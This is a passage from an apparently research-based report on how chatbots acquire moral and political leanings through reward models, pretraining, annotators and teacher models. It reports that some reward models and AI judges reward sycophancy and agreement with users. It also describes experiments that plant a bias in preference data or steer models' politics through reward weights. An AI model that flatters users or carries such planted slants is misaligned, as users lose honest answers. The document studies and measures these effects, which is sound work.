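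The researchers compared the scores with human judgments from a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million such choices covering more than 7,000 people, concepts and objects. A reward model and the volunteers put a pair of items in the same order nearly two thirds of the time, while two reward models agreed over three quarters of the time. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, but it is hard to attribute a gap of that size to either difference.

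When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest, some answers scored well on both questions, including "depends" and "impossible". A reward model that favours such answers would push a chatbot towards noncommittal replies on any contested subject, including moral ones. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was. This effect was significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but only two for a version about the "best" thing. Two answers that give the same verdict may therefore earn different scores if one uses more common words.

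A reward model's scores for one-word answers are weak evidence of how it would score a paragraph of moral argument. The ten models also came from academic and open-source developers. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so we can't tell from these scores what shaped any well-known chatbot.

### The same comparisons with different base models

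The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study by largely the same team. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines whether the difference came from the annotators or from the language models used to build the reward models.

The team again used ten leading reward models, now with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They measured how highly each model ranked words from two psychological dictionaries. One covers both "agency", or individual goals (words like "success" and "capability"), and "communion", or relationships with others ("friends", "love"). For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

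The reversal shows that the scores depend on the question. Results from the second dictionary, which covers moral foundations, did not always reverse. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did for both the best thing and the worst thing. This suggests a preference for certain vocabulary whatever the question, which an investigator who asked only about the best thing would have mistaken for a moral value.

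The researchers found the same contrast between agency and communion in the probabilities that the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama gave to each word. To test whether the contrast could persist under identical preference data, they trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and comparisons for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the beginning, shrank over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking before it closed.

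They repeated the training with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. Which dataset they used made little difference, but the amount did, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to wash out most of the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. There were two exceptions:

- Reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly by base model. That team's method preserves the base model's ability to predict text, which might also preserve its leanings, but nobody has tested this.
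- A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the other two remained after more than 100,000 comparisons.

A moral lean in a reward model may therefore have nothing to do with the annotators. An investigator can check by cross-tuning reward models, which means fitting two new ones to the same comparisons, starting from different base models. A lean that appears in both probably comes from the comparisons, although both base models could also have learned it from similar text. This test takes far less compute than retraining the chatbot.

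For a chatbot trained with DPO, the investigator can also examine the implied reward, but the raw calculation gives extreme scores to words that the model would never write, before or after training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* solves this by weighting each word by its average probability. If p is the word's probability before training and q its probability afterwards:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

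To validate the score, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". Those ten words then received the ten highest scores. The formula works for any two models. The team applied it to all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chatbots up to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored further toward Llama than "Love" did every time. But an implied reward only describes how two models differ, not why, so an investigator still has to examine the comparisons.

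### A reward with separate, readable parts

The score from an ordinary reward model does not show which features of an answer produced it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward whose parts can be inspected separately. They had a language model turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, into 329 scored items. One item measures whether an answer overstates its certainty. Harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items, so that a higher score always means more of one specific behaviour.

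The researchers kept 89 items for the experiments, mostly ones whose scores varied enough between answers to be informative. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate answers on these items and ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weight to each item so that the weighted sum of an answer's scores predicted its rank. The weights show what a model favored in practice when it ranked answers.

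The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Telling a judge to follow a written rule therefore doesn't guarantee that it will reward the right thing. Gemma's positive weight may partly reflect a trait that accompanies sycophancy, such as warmth, because this kind of fit can't always separate traits that occur together.

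Because praise may be deserved, the grader scored sycophancy by obtaining a second answer to the same question with the user's opinion removed and measuring how much the model's judgment had changed. The team then replaced the fitted weight with a penalty, used the new reward to pick the best of several candidate answers to each question, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. In the test from Sharma and colleagues, where users claim to like or dislike the same text, a stronger penalty brought the ratings for the two kinds of user much closer together in all three models. The penalty also worked for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. The researchers attribute the remaining difference partly to grading errors.

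They used the same method to shift the models' politics, raising the weight on arguing for conservative positions, lowering the weight on arguing for liberal ones by the same amount, and leaving the other weights alone. On questions covering 25 political topics, the models' answers became steadily more conservative as the change grew, including on topics left out of training. The Gemma and Qwen models could be pushed to or beyond both ends of the range that existing chatbots cover. So a reward that favours one side's arguments is enough to produce a political slant that extends to new topics. The experiment doesn't show that existing chatbots acquired their slants this way.

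In another experiment, researchers planted a known bias in the comparisons. Models recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. When the preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype, the researchers reversed the preference with a probability that they raised step by step. The chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model made more stereotyped recommendations for both jobs and films, although the biased comparisons were only about jobs. The reward built from readable items passed on very little of the bias. Its discrimination item measures whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but not which gender benefited, so it could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes.

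The preference spread from jobs to films, so a reward model's preference on a moral question may also come from comparisons about a different subject. An investigator who searches the comparisons for fish farming and finds nothing therefore can't rule out the reward model as a cause of the language model's view.

A readable reward can't reveal a preference for anything its items don't cover. On questions that set helpfulness against harm, the Gemma and Qwen versions agreed with the rankings of ordinary reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another, but agreement was lower in other tests. An investigator who fits readable items to an existing reward model should therefore check how much of the model's behaviour the items explain before relying on their weights.

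### A test for one verdict

To find out whether a reward model favours a particular verdict, the investigator needs pairs of answers that differ in nothing else. The steps are:

1. Write several dozen questions about the subject, and for each one an answer that condemns and an answer that defends. The two should match in length, tone, hedging and number of reasons, and readers should find them equally well argued.
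2. Score both answers and subtract one score from the other. Only differences within a question mean anything. Among the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied, the average score for the same question ranged from about −30 to about 17.
3. Keep the verdict the same and change only the length, then only the tone, then only the hedging.
4. Take answers from the checkpoint just before preference optimization and count how often its condemning and defending answers have each of these features.
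5. Draw many answers from that checkpoint, keep the highest-scoring one for each question, and see whether condemnation becomes more common.

Suppose that the tests on fish farming give these average gaps:

| Difference between the two answers | Gap in score |
|---|---|
| Condemns fish farming instead of defending it | 0.05 |
| Sounds concerned instead of neutral | 0.40 |
| 300 words long instead of 150 | 0.15 |
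| Hedged instead of unhedged | −0.10 |

The verdict itself has little effect on this reward model's scores. But suppose the checkpoint sounds concerned in 70% of its condemning answers and in 20% of its defending ones, while length and hedging are equally common in both. If the effects add up, the condemning answers score 0.05 + 0.40 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.25 higher on average. If the two verdicts start out equally common and β = 5, training would raise the share of condemning answers to about 76%. If tone did not affect the score, the share would reach only 56%. Most of the change would be a training artifact, because a reward for sounding concerned would push the chatbot towards condemnation whether or not fish farming is wrong.

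A reward for agreeing with the user can be measured with the same pairs, in the same way as the opinion-swap test on the chatbot itself. The investigator adds to each question a user who condemns fish farming, and then one who defends it. If the condemning answer leads by 0.35 for the first user and trails by 0.15 for the second, then:

lean towards condemning = (0.35 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.10

reward for agreeing = (0.35 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.25

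### When a higher score is justified

A higher score for one verdict is not a defect in itself. Developers want a reward model to score correct answers above incorrect ones, and some moral verdicts may be better supported than others. The higher score may come from better arguments, or from a principle about suffering that the reward model learned from other cases.

Changing the facts of the case helps show whether the reward model simply prefers condemnation. The investigator can write matched pairs about farming seaweed, which has no nervous system, and about keeping dogs in conditions like those of farmed fish. If condemnation earns the same advantage in every case, the reward model scores it higher regardless of the facts. If the advantage vanishes for seaweed and grows for dogs, the score depends on something like suffering, as expected if the reward model has learned a principle. The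 score could also depend on which animals people are fond of, so the test should include an animal that clearly suffers but that few people like, such as a rat.

Even if a reward model passes these tests, it may not have caused the chatbot's verdict, since β might have been too small for the gap to matter. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after preference optimization shows how much the verdict changed during that stage, which is the change the reward model would have to account for.

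Finding no gap is also weak evidence against an unintended preference, because the reward model may react only to longer arguments than the investigator wrote, or to a feature that nobody thought to vary.

If the comparisons do favour one verdict, annotators with a strong prior view and annotators who weighed the arguments fairly could have produced the same scores. Telling them apart requires knowing who the annotators were and what they already believed.

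## Testing whether the annotators' backgrounds explain the view

If the comparisons favour condemning fish farming, the reason may simply be who judged them.

An answer's share of wins is an average over the groups in the pool, weighted by each group's size. Suppose vegetarians prefer a condemning answer to an equally good defending one 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. If 15% of the public are vegetarians, a representative pool would choose the condemning answer in 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.45, or about 50%, of comparisons. A pool that was half vegetarian would choose it in 62.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the representative pool gives the condemning answer almost no lead in score, while the half-vegetarian pool gives it a lead of 0.51. If the chatbot initially condemns fish farming in half of its answers, training at β = 5 would raise that share to 51% with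 the representative pool and to 93% with the half-vegetarian pool.

Majority voting makes this worse. Developers often collect several judgments of the same item and keep only the most common one. This helps with factual questions, because careless mistakes cancel out, but on moral questions it discards the minority view. Panels of three people drawn from the half-vegetarian pool would choose condemnation 68% of the time, raising condemnation's lead from 0.51 to 0.77 and the chatbot's final figure from 93% to 98%. With very large panels, condemnation would win every vote, and the data would omit the 37.5% of judgments that went the other way.

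Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured what is lost when annotators' disagreements are settled by majority vote. About three people on average rated each of their chatbot answers, and for 85% of the answers the ratings differed. They then trained models on several versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. But averaging and voting both leave one rating per answer, and averaging lowered toxicity much more, so the dissenters' ratings contained useful information.

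### Splitting the comparisons by group

To test whether the annotators' backgrounds explain a verdict, the investigator divides the comparisons according to who made them and takes the same number from each group. A separate copy of the same starting model is then trained on each part, with identical settings, and both copies answer the same moral questions. Two more copies, trained on a random split of all the annotators, show how far two models drift apart by chance. Invented results for fish farming might look like this:

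| Model | Answers that condemn fish farming |
|---|---|
| Before preference optimization | 40% |
| Trained on vegetarians' comparisons | 75% |
| Trained on other annotators' comparisons | 45% |
| Trained on random half A | 58% |
| Trained on random half B | 61% |

The 30-point gap between the vegetarians' model and the other annotators' model is ten times the gap between the random halves' models, and the other annotators' comparisons barely changed the model's view. In this case, the make-up of the pool would explain most of the view. If both groups' models had ended up near 70%, the cause would have to be something the groups share, such as a preference for answers that sound concerned.

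The test works only if the annotator pool includes both groups and both judged the same kind of material. A pool with no conservatives, for example, can't be split by politics. When annotators write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM, the groups often judge different kinds of material, so splitting the comparisons by group would also split them by topic.

Ali and colleagues ran the test for gender, political orientation and ethnicity. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers drawn at random from a shared set of 1,761. Participants rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings. Every prompt concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering.

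The demographic groups judged the same answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer higher for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

For each contrast, the team trained one model on each group's ratings with DPO, using the same number of ratings for each group. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the effect of training on all participants' ratings, relative to no training.

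| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the groups' models | Effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.083 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.242 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. A difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. That is still more than half of training's total effect on emotional awareness. The difference between men and women is only a seventh of training's effect on toxicity. These comparisons are rough, because each group's model had less data. The 138 Black participants, for example, could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

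The emotional-awareness results are odd. Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as *more* emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps generous raters distinguish less between answers, and DPO learns only from differences in ratings. Or GPT-4o-mini, the grader, may judge emotional awareness more as liberal and White raters do, in which case the experiment partly measures agreement with the grader. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the experts might judge emotional awareness the same way.

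Ali and colleagues found that training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change emotional awareness. Training on liberal instead of conservative ratings of emotional awareness, or White instead of Black ones, did not significantly change toxicity. They conclude that the groups' preferences shape only the quality being rated, but their other results suggest a weaker conclusion. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on emotional-awareness ratings alone lowered toxicity by about 0.15, so training on one quality clearly affects the other. If the 0.035 toxicity gap between the models trained on men's and women's ratings carried over in the same proportion, emotional awareness would differ by about 0.01, which the experiment could easily have missed.

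Both qualities mostly concern how an answer sounds, so the experiment did not measure moral verdicts. A model can be polite and emotionally aware whether it condemns or defends fish farming. Moral outlook could have entered the ratings, because the team produced some of the answers by telling the model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality. But they did not test whether the trained models took different sides. The experiment is good evidence that annotators' backgrounds can affect a model's tone, but it gives only a reason to suspect that they affect its verdicts.

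Demographic groups may also be the wrong way to split annotators. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so people of the same gender, politics or ethnicity still disagreed a great deal. For a verdict on fish farming, splitting annotators by diet or views on animals would probably be more informative, if that information had been collected.

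### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, approached the question from the other end, comparing reward models' preferences with the opinions of different groups of people. Elle took seven open reward models and had each one score every possible answer to a survey question. Each set of scores became a set of percentages through the formula

share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

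Elle then compared these percentages with people's answers to OpinionQA and PRISM, using alignment scores of the kind that Santurkar and colleagues introduced.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, scores ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for one OpenAssistant model. But on OpinionQA, the models mostly matched the same groups best and worst. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views and some religious groups ranked low.

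This seems to contradict Santurkar and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's models moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated people after further training, which included human feedback. If reward models favour the views of less-educated Southerners, training chatbots with them should push the chatbots the other way.

The most likely explanation is that the match mostly reflects the small gaps between the reward models' scores, rather than the opinions they favor. If a reward model gives four survey answers scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the formula turns them into 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, which is almost an even spread. A model whose scores were 20 times larger would rank the answers in the same order, but its percentages would be 86%, 12%, 2% and 0%. A reward model with small gaps between its scores will therefore resemble whichever people are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and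 colleagues found that low earners and political moderates were among the most evenly divided groups in the same Pew surveys, which fits Elle's rankings. An investigator can check this explanation by ranking the groups by how close their answers are to an even spread, then seeing whether the reward models' rankings add any information.

Other explanations are possible. The reward models came from open-source and academic projects, whose annotators may have differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models learned from example answers as well as from a reward, so their liberal lean could have come from whoever wrote the examples. The match with less-educated people is also one of the less consistent findings, because the rankings that Elle's models gave to levels of education had a correlation of only 0.42, compared with 0.91 for income.

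Elle's results can't be traced to the annotators' backgrounds. The seven models ranked the groups similarly even though they learned from different comparisons, at least one set of which came from a project that used AI feedback. Seven annotator pools with the same outlook could produce that pattern, but so could the way reward models score short survey answers.

### Finding out what annotators rewarded

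The split-by-group test starts from a suspicion about a group and a verdict. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that needs no prior suspicion. It has three steps:

1. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 features that it has learned from the whole dataset.
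2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only descriptions that also fit new pairs.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The first two steps already show which preferences a dataset could teach. If no pair of answers differs on whether fish farming is wrong, the split-by-group test is probably not worth running. How much the pairs differ in content depends heavily on how the answers were produced. PRISM's answers come independently from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages. In Community Alignment, another dataset, a single model wrote four answers with diverse values, and the pairs differ much more in content.

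The third step is to examine what the annotators chose. Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets and found that some annotator pools rewarded behavior that others penalized. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. In PRISM, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points, and declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. Developers who mix such datasets therefore shape the model's outlook through the proportions they choose, whether or not they intend to.

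Small changes to the labels can have a large effect. The researchers reversed the preference in 1,000 LMArena comparisons where users had most clearly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data picked the safe answer in 46.2% of safety tests, up from 8.9%, and did about as well as before on everything else.

The method also offers a cheaper check than retraining when a dataset records which annotator made each choice. Movva and colleagues gave every annotator a personal weight for each feature:

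log-odds of preferring answer A = constant + weight × (feature in A minus feature in B) + length term

The researchers assumed that annotators' weights for each feature follow a bell curve around the dataset's average, and estimated its standard deviation, which shows how much annotators differ. In Community Alignment, the deviation was by far the largest for whether an answer uses paragraphs or bulleted lists (0.42, against 0.22 for the next feature). If the average weight for a feature such as "condemns fish farming" were 0.2, a deviation of 0.1 would mean that about 98% of annotators lean towards condemnation, and hiring different people from the same population would change little. With a deviation of 0.4, only 69% would lean that way, and the mix of annotators could matter a lot.

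An ordinary reward model predicted the annotators' choices better than guessing did, and the features accounted for about two thirds of that improvement. The rest could reflect a moral preference that the features don't capture.

### When the annotator is another model

Many developers now have a language model make the comparisons, as with the machine-graded data for OLMo 2. These comparisons can't be split by the annotator's age, gender or ethnicity. The annotating model passes on the slant it got from its own training.

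A model used as an annotator also provides a very narrow range of judgments. Ali and colleagues cite research on 15,000 people in five countries, which found that the preferences of 21 language models varied far less than people's. A single teacher model that prefers the condemning answer in 95% of comparisons gives condemnation a score lead of 2.9, compared with 0.51 from the half-vegetarian pool. This largely removes minority judgments, as a majority vote by a very large panel would.

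Written rules do not remove the slant, as Gaebler and colleagues found when their three models applied the same constitution differently.

When a model, called the teacher, judged the training pairs, the equivalent of the split-by-group test is to swap the teacher. The investigator has two or more models from different developers judge the same pairs, trains a copy of the starting model on each set of judgments, and asks the copies the moral question. If the copies' verdicts differ in the same direction as their teachers' verdicts, the teacher is probably the source. If all the copies agree, the cause may be the answers being compared or the starting model, but the teachers may also have learned the same slant from similar text. Adding a set of human judgments helps to separate these cases. A person or a model that was not a teacher should score the final answers, since a teacher will tend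 to favor answers that match its own.

If the view came from the teacher, the next question is where the teacher got it. It may have learned to condemn fish farming from its own annotators, or it may have applied a principle about suffering. If the teacher is a closed commercial model, outsiders can't run the earlier tests that need its checkpoints or training data.

### When the records are missing

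Most comparison datasets record little about who made the choices, but an investigator can still look at what the choices rewarded. Besides the method of Movva and colleagues, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how a language model can extract written principles from existing comparisons, which people can then read for signs of bias. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as this older method, including the LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which the older method missed.

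Guessing the annotators' backgrounds from their preferences is risky. In Community Alignment, 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, yet answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model trained on these choices might still give lower scores to answers that raise environmental concerns where they do matter. That would be an artifact of training, and the annotators' politics would not explain it.

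Telling a reward model to judge like a member of some group is also no substitute. Elle tried three ways of doing this and found that most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the instruction.

The best remedy is to recruit new people whose backgrounds are known and have them judge a sample of the same comparisons. Suppose the new vegetarians choose the condemning answer 80% of the time, the other recruits choose it 45% of the time, and the original annotators chose it 62.5% of the time. If w is the share of vegetarians in the original pool, then 0.80w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.625, which gives w = 0.5. The original annotators chose the condemning answer as often as a pool that was half vegetarian would have.

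The original annotators may not have been such a mix, because very different groups can produce the same total. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50%. The estimate of w becomes more convincing if the same mix of recruits also reproduces the original annotators' choices on other subjects that divide vegetarians from everyone else, such as hunting or leather.

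## Telling a moral view from a political slant

If the original annotators were mostly left-wing, a model trained on their choices would probably lean left, but a model that had reasoned from a principle to left-wing conclusions would give the same answers. Many moral questions divide political parties, so almost any consistent view on them will match one side. A person can hold such a view without having taken it from a party. In the United States, someone who thinks the state may never take a life will agree with many Democrats about the death penalty, and someone who thinks a fetus has the same right to life as a newborn will agree with many Republicans about abortion.

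A single verdict that matches a party's position is weak evidence of political slant. An investigator has to look at how the model handles many issues and whether it treats the two sides alike.

### The party-line test

Political parties hold sets of positions that no obvious principle connects. A person's view on gun laws, for example, often predicts their views on the minimum wage and nuclear power. In the party-line test, the investigator chooses issues that divide the parties but share no principle, finds where the model departs from the public as a whole, and notes which party each departure favours. If each departure favoured one party or the other at random, nine or more out of ten would favour the same party only about 2% of the time.

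Even such a result could arise without a political slant, because one difference in moral outlook can affect many issues. For example, Kirgis found that newer models have shifted towards care and fairness and away from loyalty and authority. The psychologists who developed these categories report a similar difference between American liberals and conservatives. A model with this outlook would often side with liberals without having learned any party's positions.

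The most useful issues for this test are those where the model's own principle supports the left on one question and the right on another. Suppose a model defends legal cannabis because adults may take risks with their own health. The same principle counts against banning large sugary drinks, a ban that American conservatives are more likely to oppose. A model that applies the principle will side with liberals on cannabis and with conservatives on drinks. A model with a left-wing slant will support both legal cannabis and the ban, while one with a right-wing slant will oppose the ban in the name of personal freedom but still want cannabis to be illegal. There may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, such as the danger from drivers who have used cannabis, so the investigator needs to test several such pairs.

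### The side-swap test

The investigator can also keep the case the same and change only its politics. Here is an invented pair:

- A bus company sacks a driver for carrying a banner at a peaceful weekend march **for** stricter gun laws.
- A bus company sacks a driver for carrying a banner at a peaceful weekend march **against** stricter gun laws.

The investigator first asks whether employers may punish lawful political activity outside work. Suppose the model says that they may not. The investigator then asks many times whether each sacking was wrong, and adds a version in which the march was about a new bypass:

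| What the march was about | Answers that call the sacking wrong |
|---|---|
| For stricter gun laws | 92% |
| Against stricter gun laws | 64% |
| Against a new bypass | 90% |

The model's stated principle doesn't mention guns, so it can't explain the 28-point gap. The bypass version shows the model is unusually harsh on the driver who opposes stricter gun laws, rather than unusually kind to the other. If the first two figures were reversed, the model would have the opposite slant. To rule out something peculiar to guns, the investigator would average the gap over several dozen pairs on different subjects.

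A model can pass this test and still have a slant, because the slant may lie in which principles it holds. A model that ranks economic freedom above equality, for example, may do so consistently whichever party proposes a policy. The party-line test can sometimes detect such a slant, because a principle of economic freedom also has consequences that conservatives dislike, such as fewer limits on immigrant labour.

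### Where a slant comes from

Early work looked for the source of political slant in pretraining. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. They then scored each model on a social and an economic scale, both from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative), using the 62-statement questionnaire that Röttger and colleagues later showed to be unreliable. Left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in its own direction. Most of the shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale.

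The slanted models also treated the two sides differently in practical tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained them to detect misinformation, those trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning news outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while those trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. These experiments show that pretraining text can produce a slant, but the models did not go through the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

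Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, blame that later training, which they call post-training. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models from seven developers in the United States, France and China, using a side-swap test with countries in place of parties. Each of 79 scenarios describes a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, in both orders, and wrote every scenario in English, French and Chinese. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in the first answer and its opponent in the second. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually switched in this way.

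A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. With English prompts, the four Chinese-made models scored as follows on favouring China:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | 2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

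The three Western-made models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. So six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but if each direction were decided by a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM's base version was so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training.

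The effect of prompt language was less clear. Mistral, the French model, scored −1.46 on favouring France when the prompts were in English and 0.45 when they were in French. But in English it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, which makes the comparison weak. Chinese prompts made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China, but on average the change was not reliably larger than in their base versions.

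The best evidence that Qwen's preference is a slant comes from invented countries, which have no past conduct that could justify a preference. Among eight made-up names, Qwen's chat version favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, the most (0.88) and Bretherland, which sounds English, the least (−1.03). Mistral favoured Bretherland the most. But Qwen's slant depended on how the researchers asked. When it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its score for China fell to 0.84, and it chose China about as often as the opponent.

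The study does not fully support its title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. Post-training also uses data, some of it written by machines, and the researchers could not tell which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether anyone intended them. They acknowledge that the base models may have had leanings that forced-choice questions did not reveal.

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, tried to get more meaningful answers from base models by giving them context. They used questionnaires that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had filled in when they were candidates. The model read one member's answers to 60 political questions and predicted whether that member would agree with another statement. The researchers defined bias as the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of members who actually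 said "yes".

Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, had a small or moderate effect on most statements but sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. For the statement that it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time, the bias went from +17.7 points to −28.9 in the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models and from +21.0 to −26.5 in the larger.

Instruction tuning seems to have made noncommittal models disagree with the statement, although the result looks like a switch from a conservative lean to a liberal one. Only about 30% of the members had agreed with the statement, so the base models were giving "yes" a probability of about 48% and 51%, much as models with no view would. The tuned models gave it about 1% and 3%. Across the seven statements Haller and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 leaned mostly to one side, the liberal one.

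These studies and the immigration results in *Value Drifts* suggest that later training strongly affects which side a chatbot appears to take, though the base model may already have a latent lean.

### A lean that came from training for truth

A political lean can appear even when the training data contains almost no politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, first tested three open reward models trained on ordinary human comparisons. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Annotators' opinions could have caused this, so the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones.

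The researchers trained three sizes of the base model Pythia on each of four datasets, training each of the 12 combinations five times. The datasets were questions that tempt models to repeat falsehoods, facts from Wikipedia, scientific facts, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. To test for political slant, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement was that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one was that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

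The lean differed by topic. Each number in this table is the sum of the overall and topic effects that Fulay and colleagues estimated, and shows how much higher left-leaning statements scored than right-leaning ones. A negative number means that right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column can be compared.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
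|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The truth-trained models preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty and, slightly, on taxation, so they did not take one party's side on every topic. On animal rights, the ordinary models leaned almost as far left as on climate change, while the truth-trained models hardly leaned at all. An investigator who traces a verdict on fish farming to an ordinary reward model has reason to suspect the human comparisons it was trained on, although the two groups of reward models also had different base models, which could explain the difference.

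Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean in the truth-trained models, one of which was that the supposedly factual data contained political content. They searched the data for political keywords and had GPT-3.5 check a sample. About 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others touched on politics, and the lean appeared even though they removed those examples before training.

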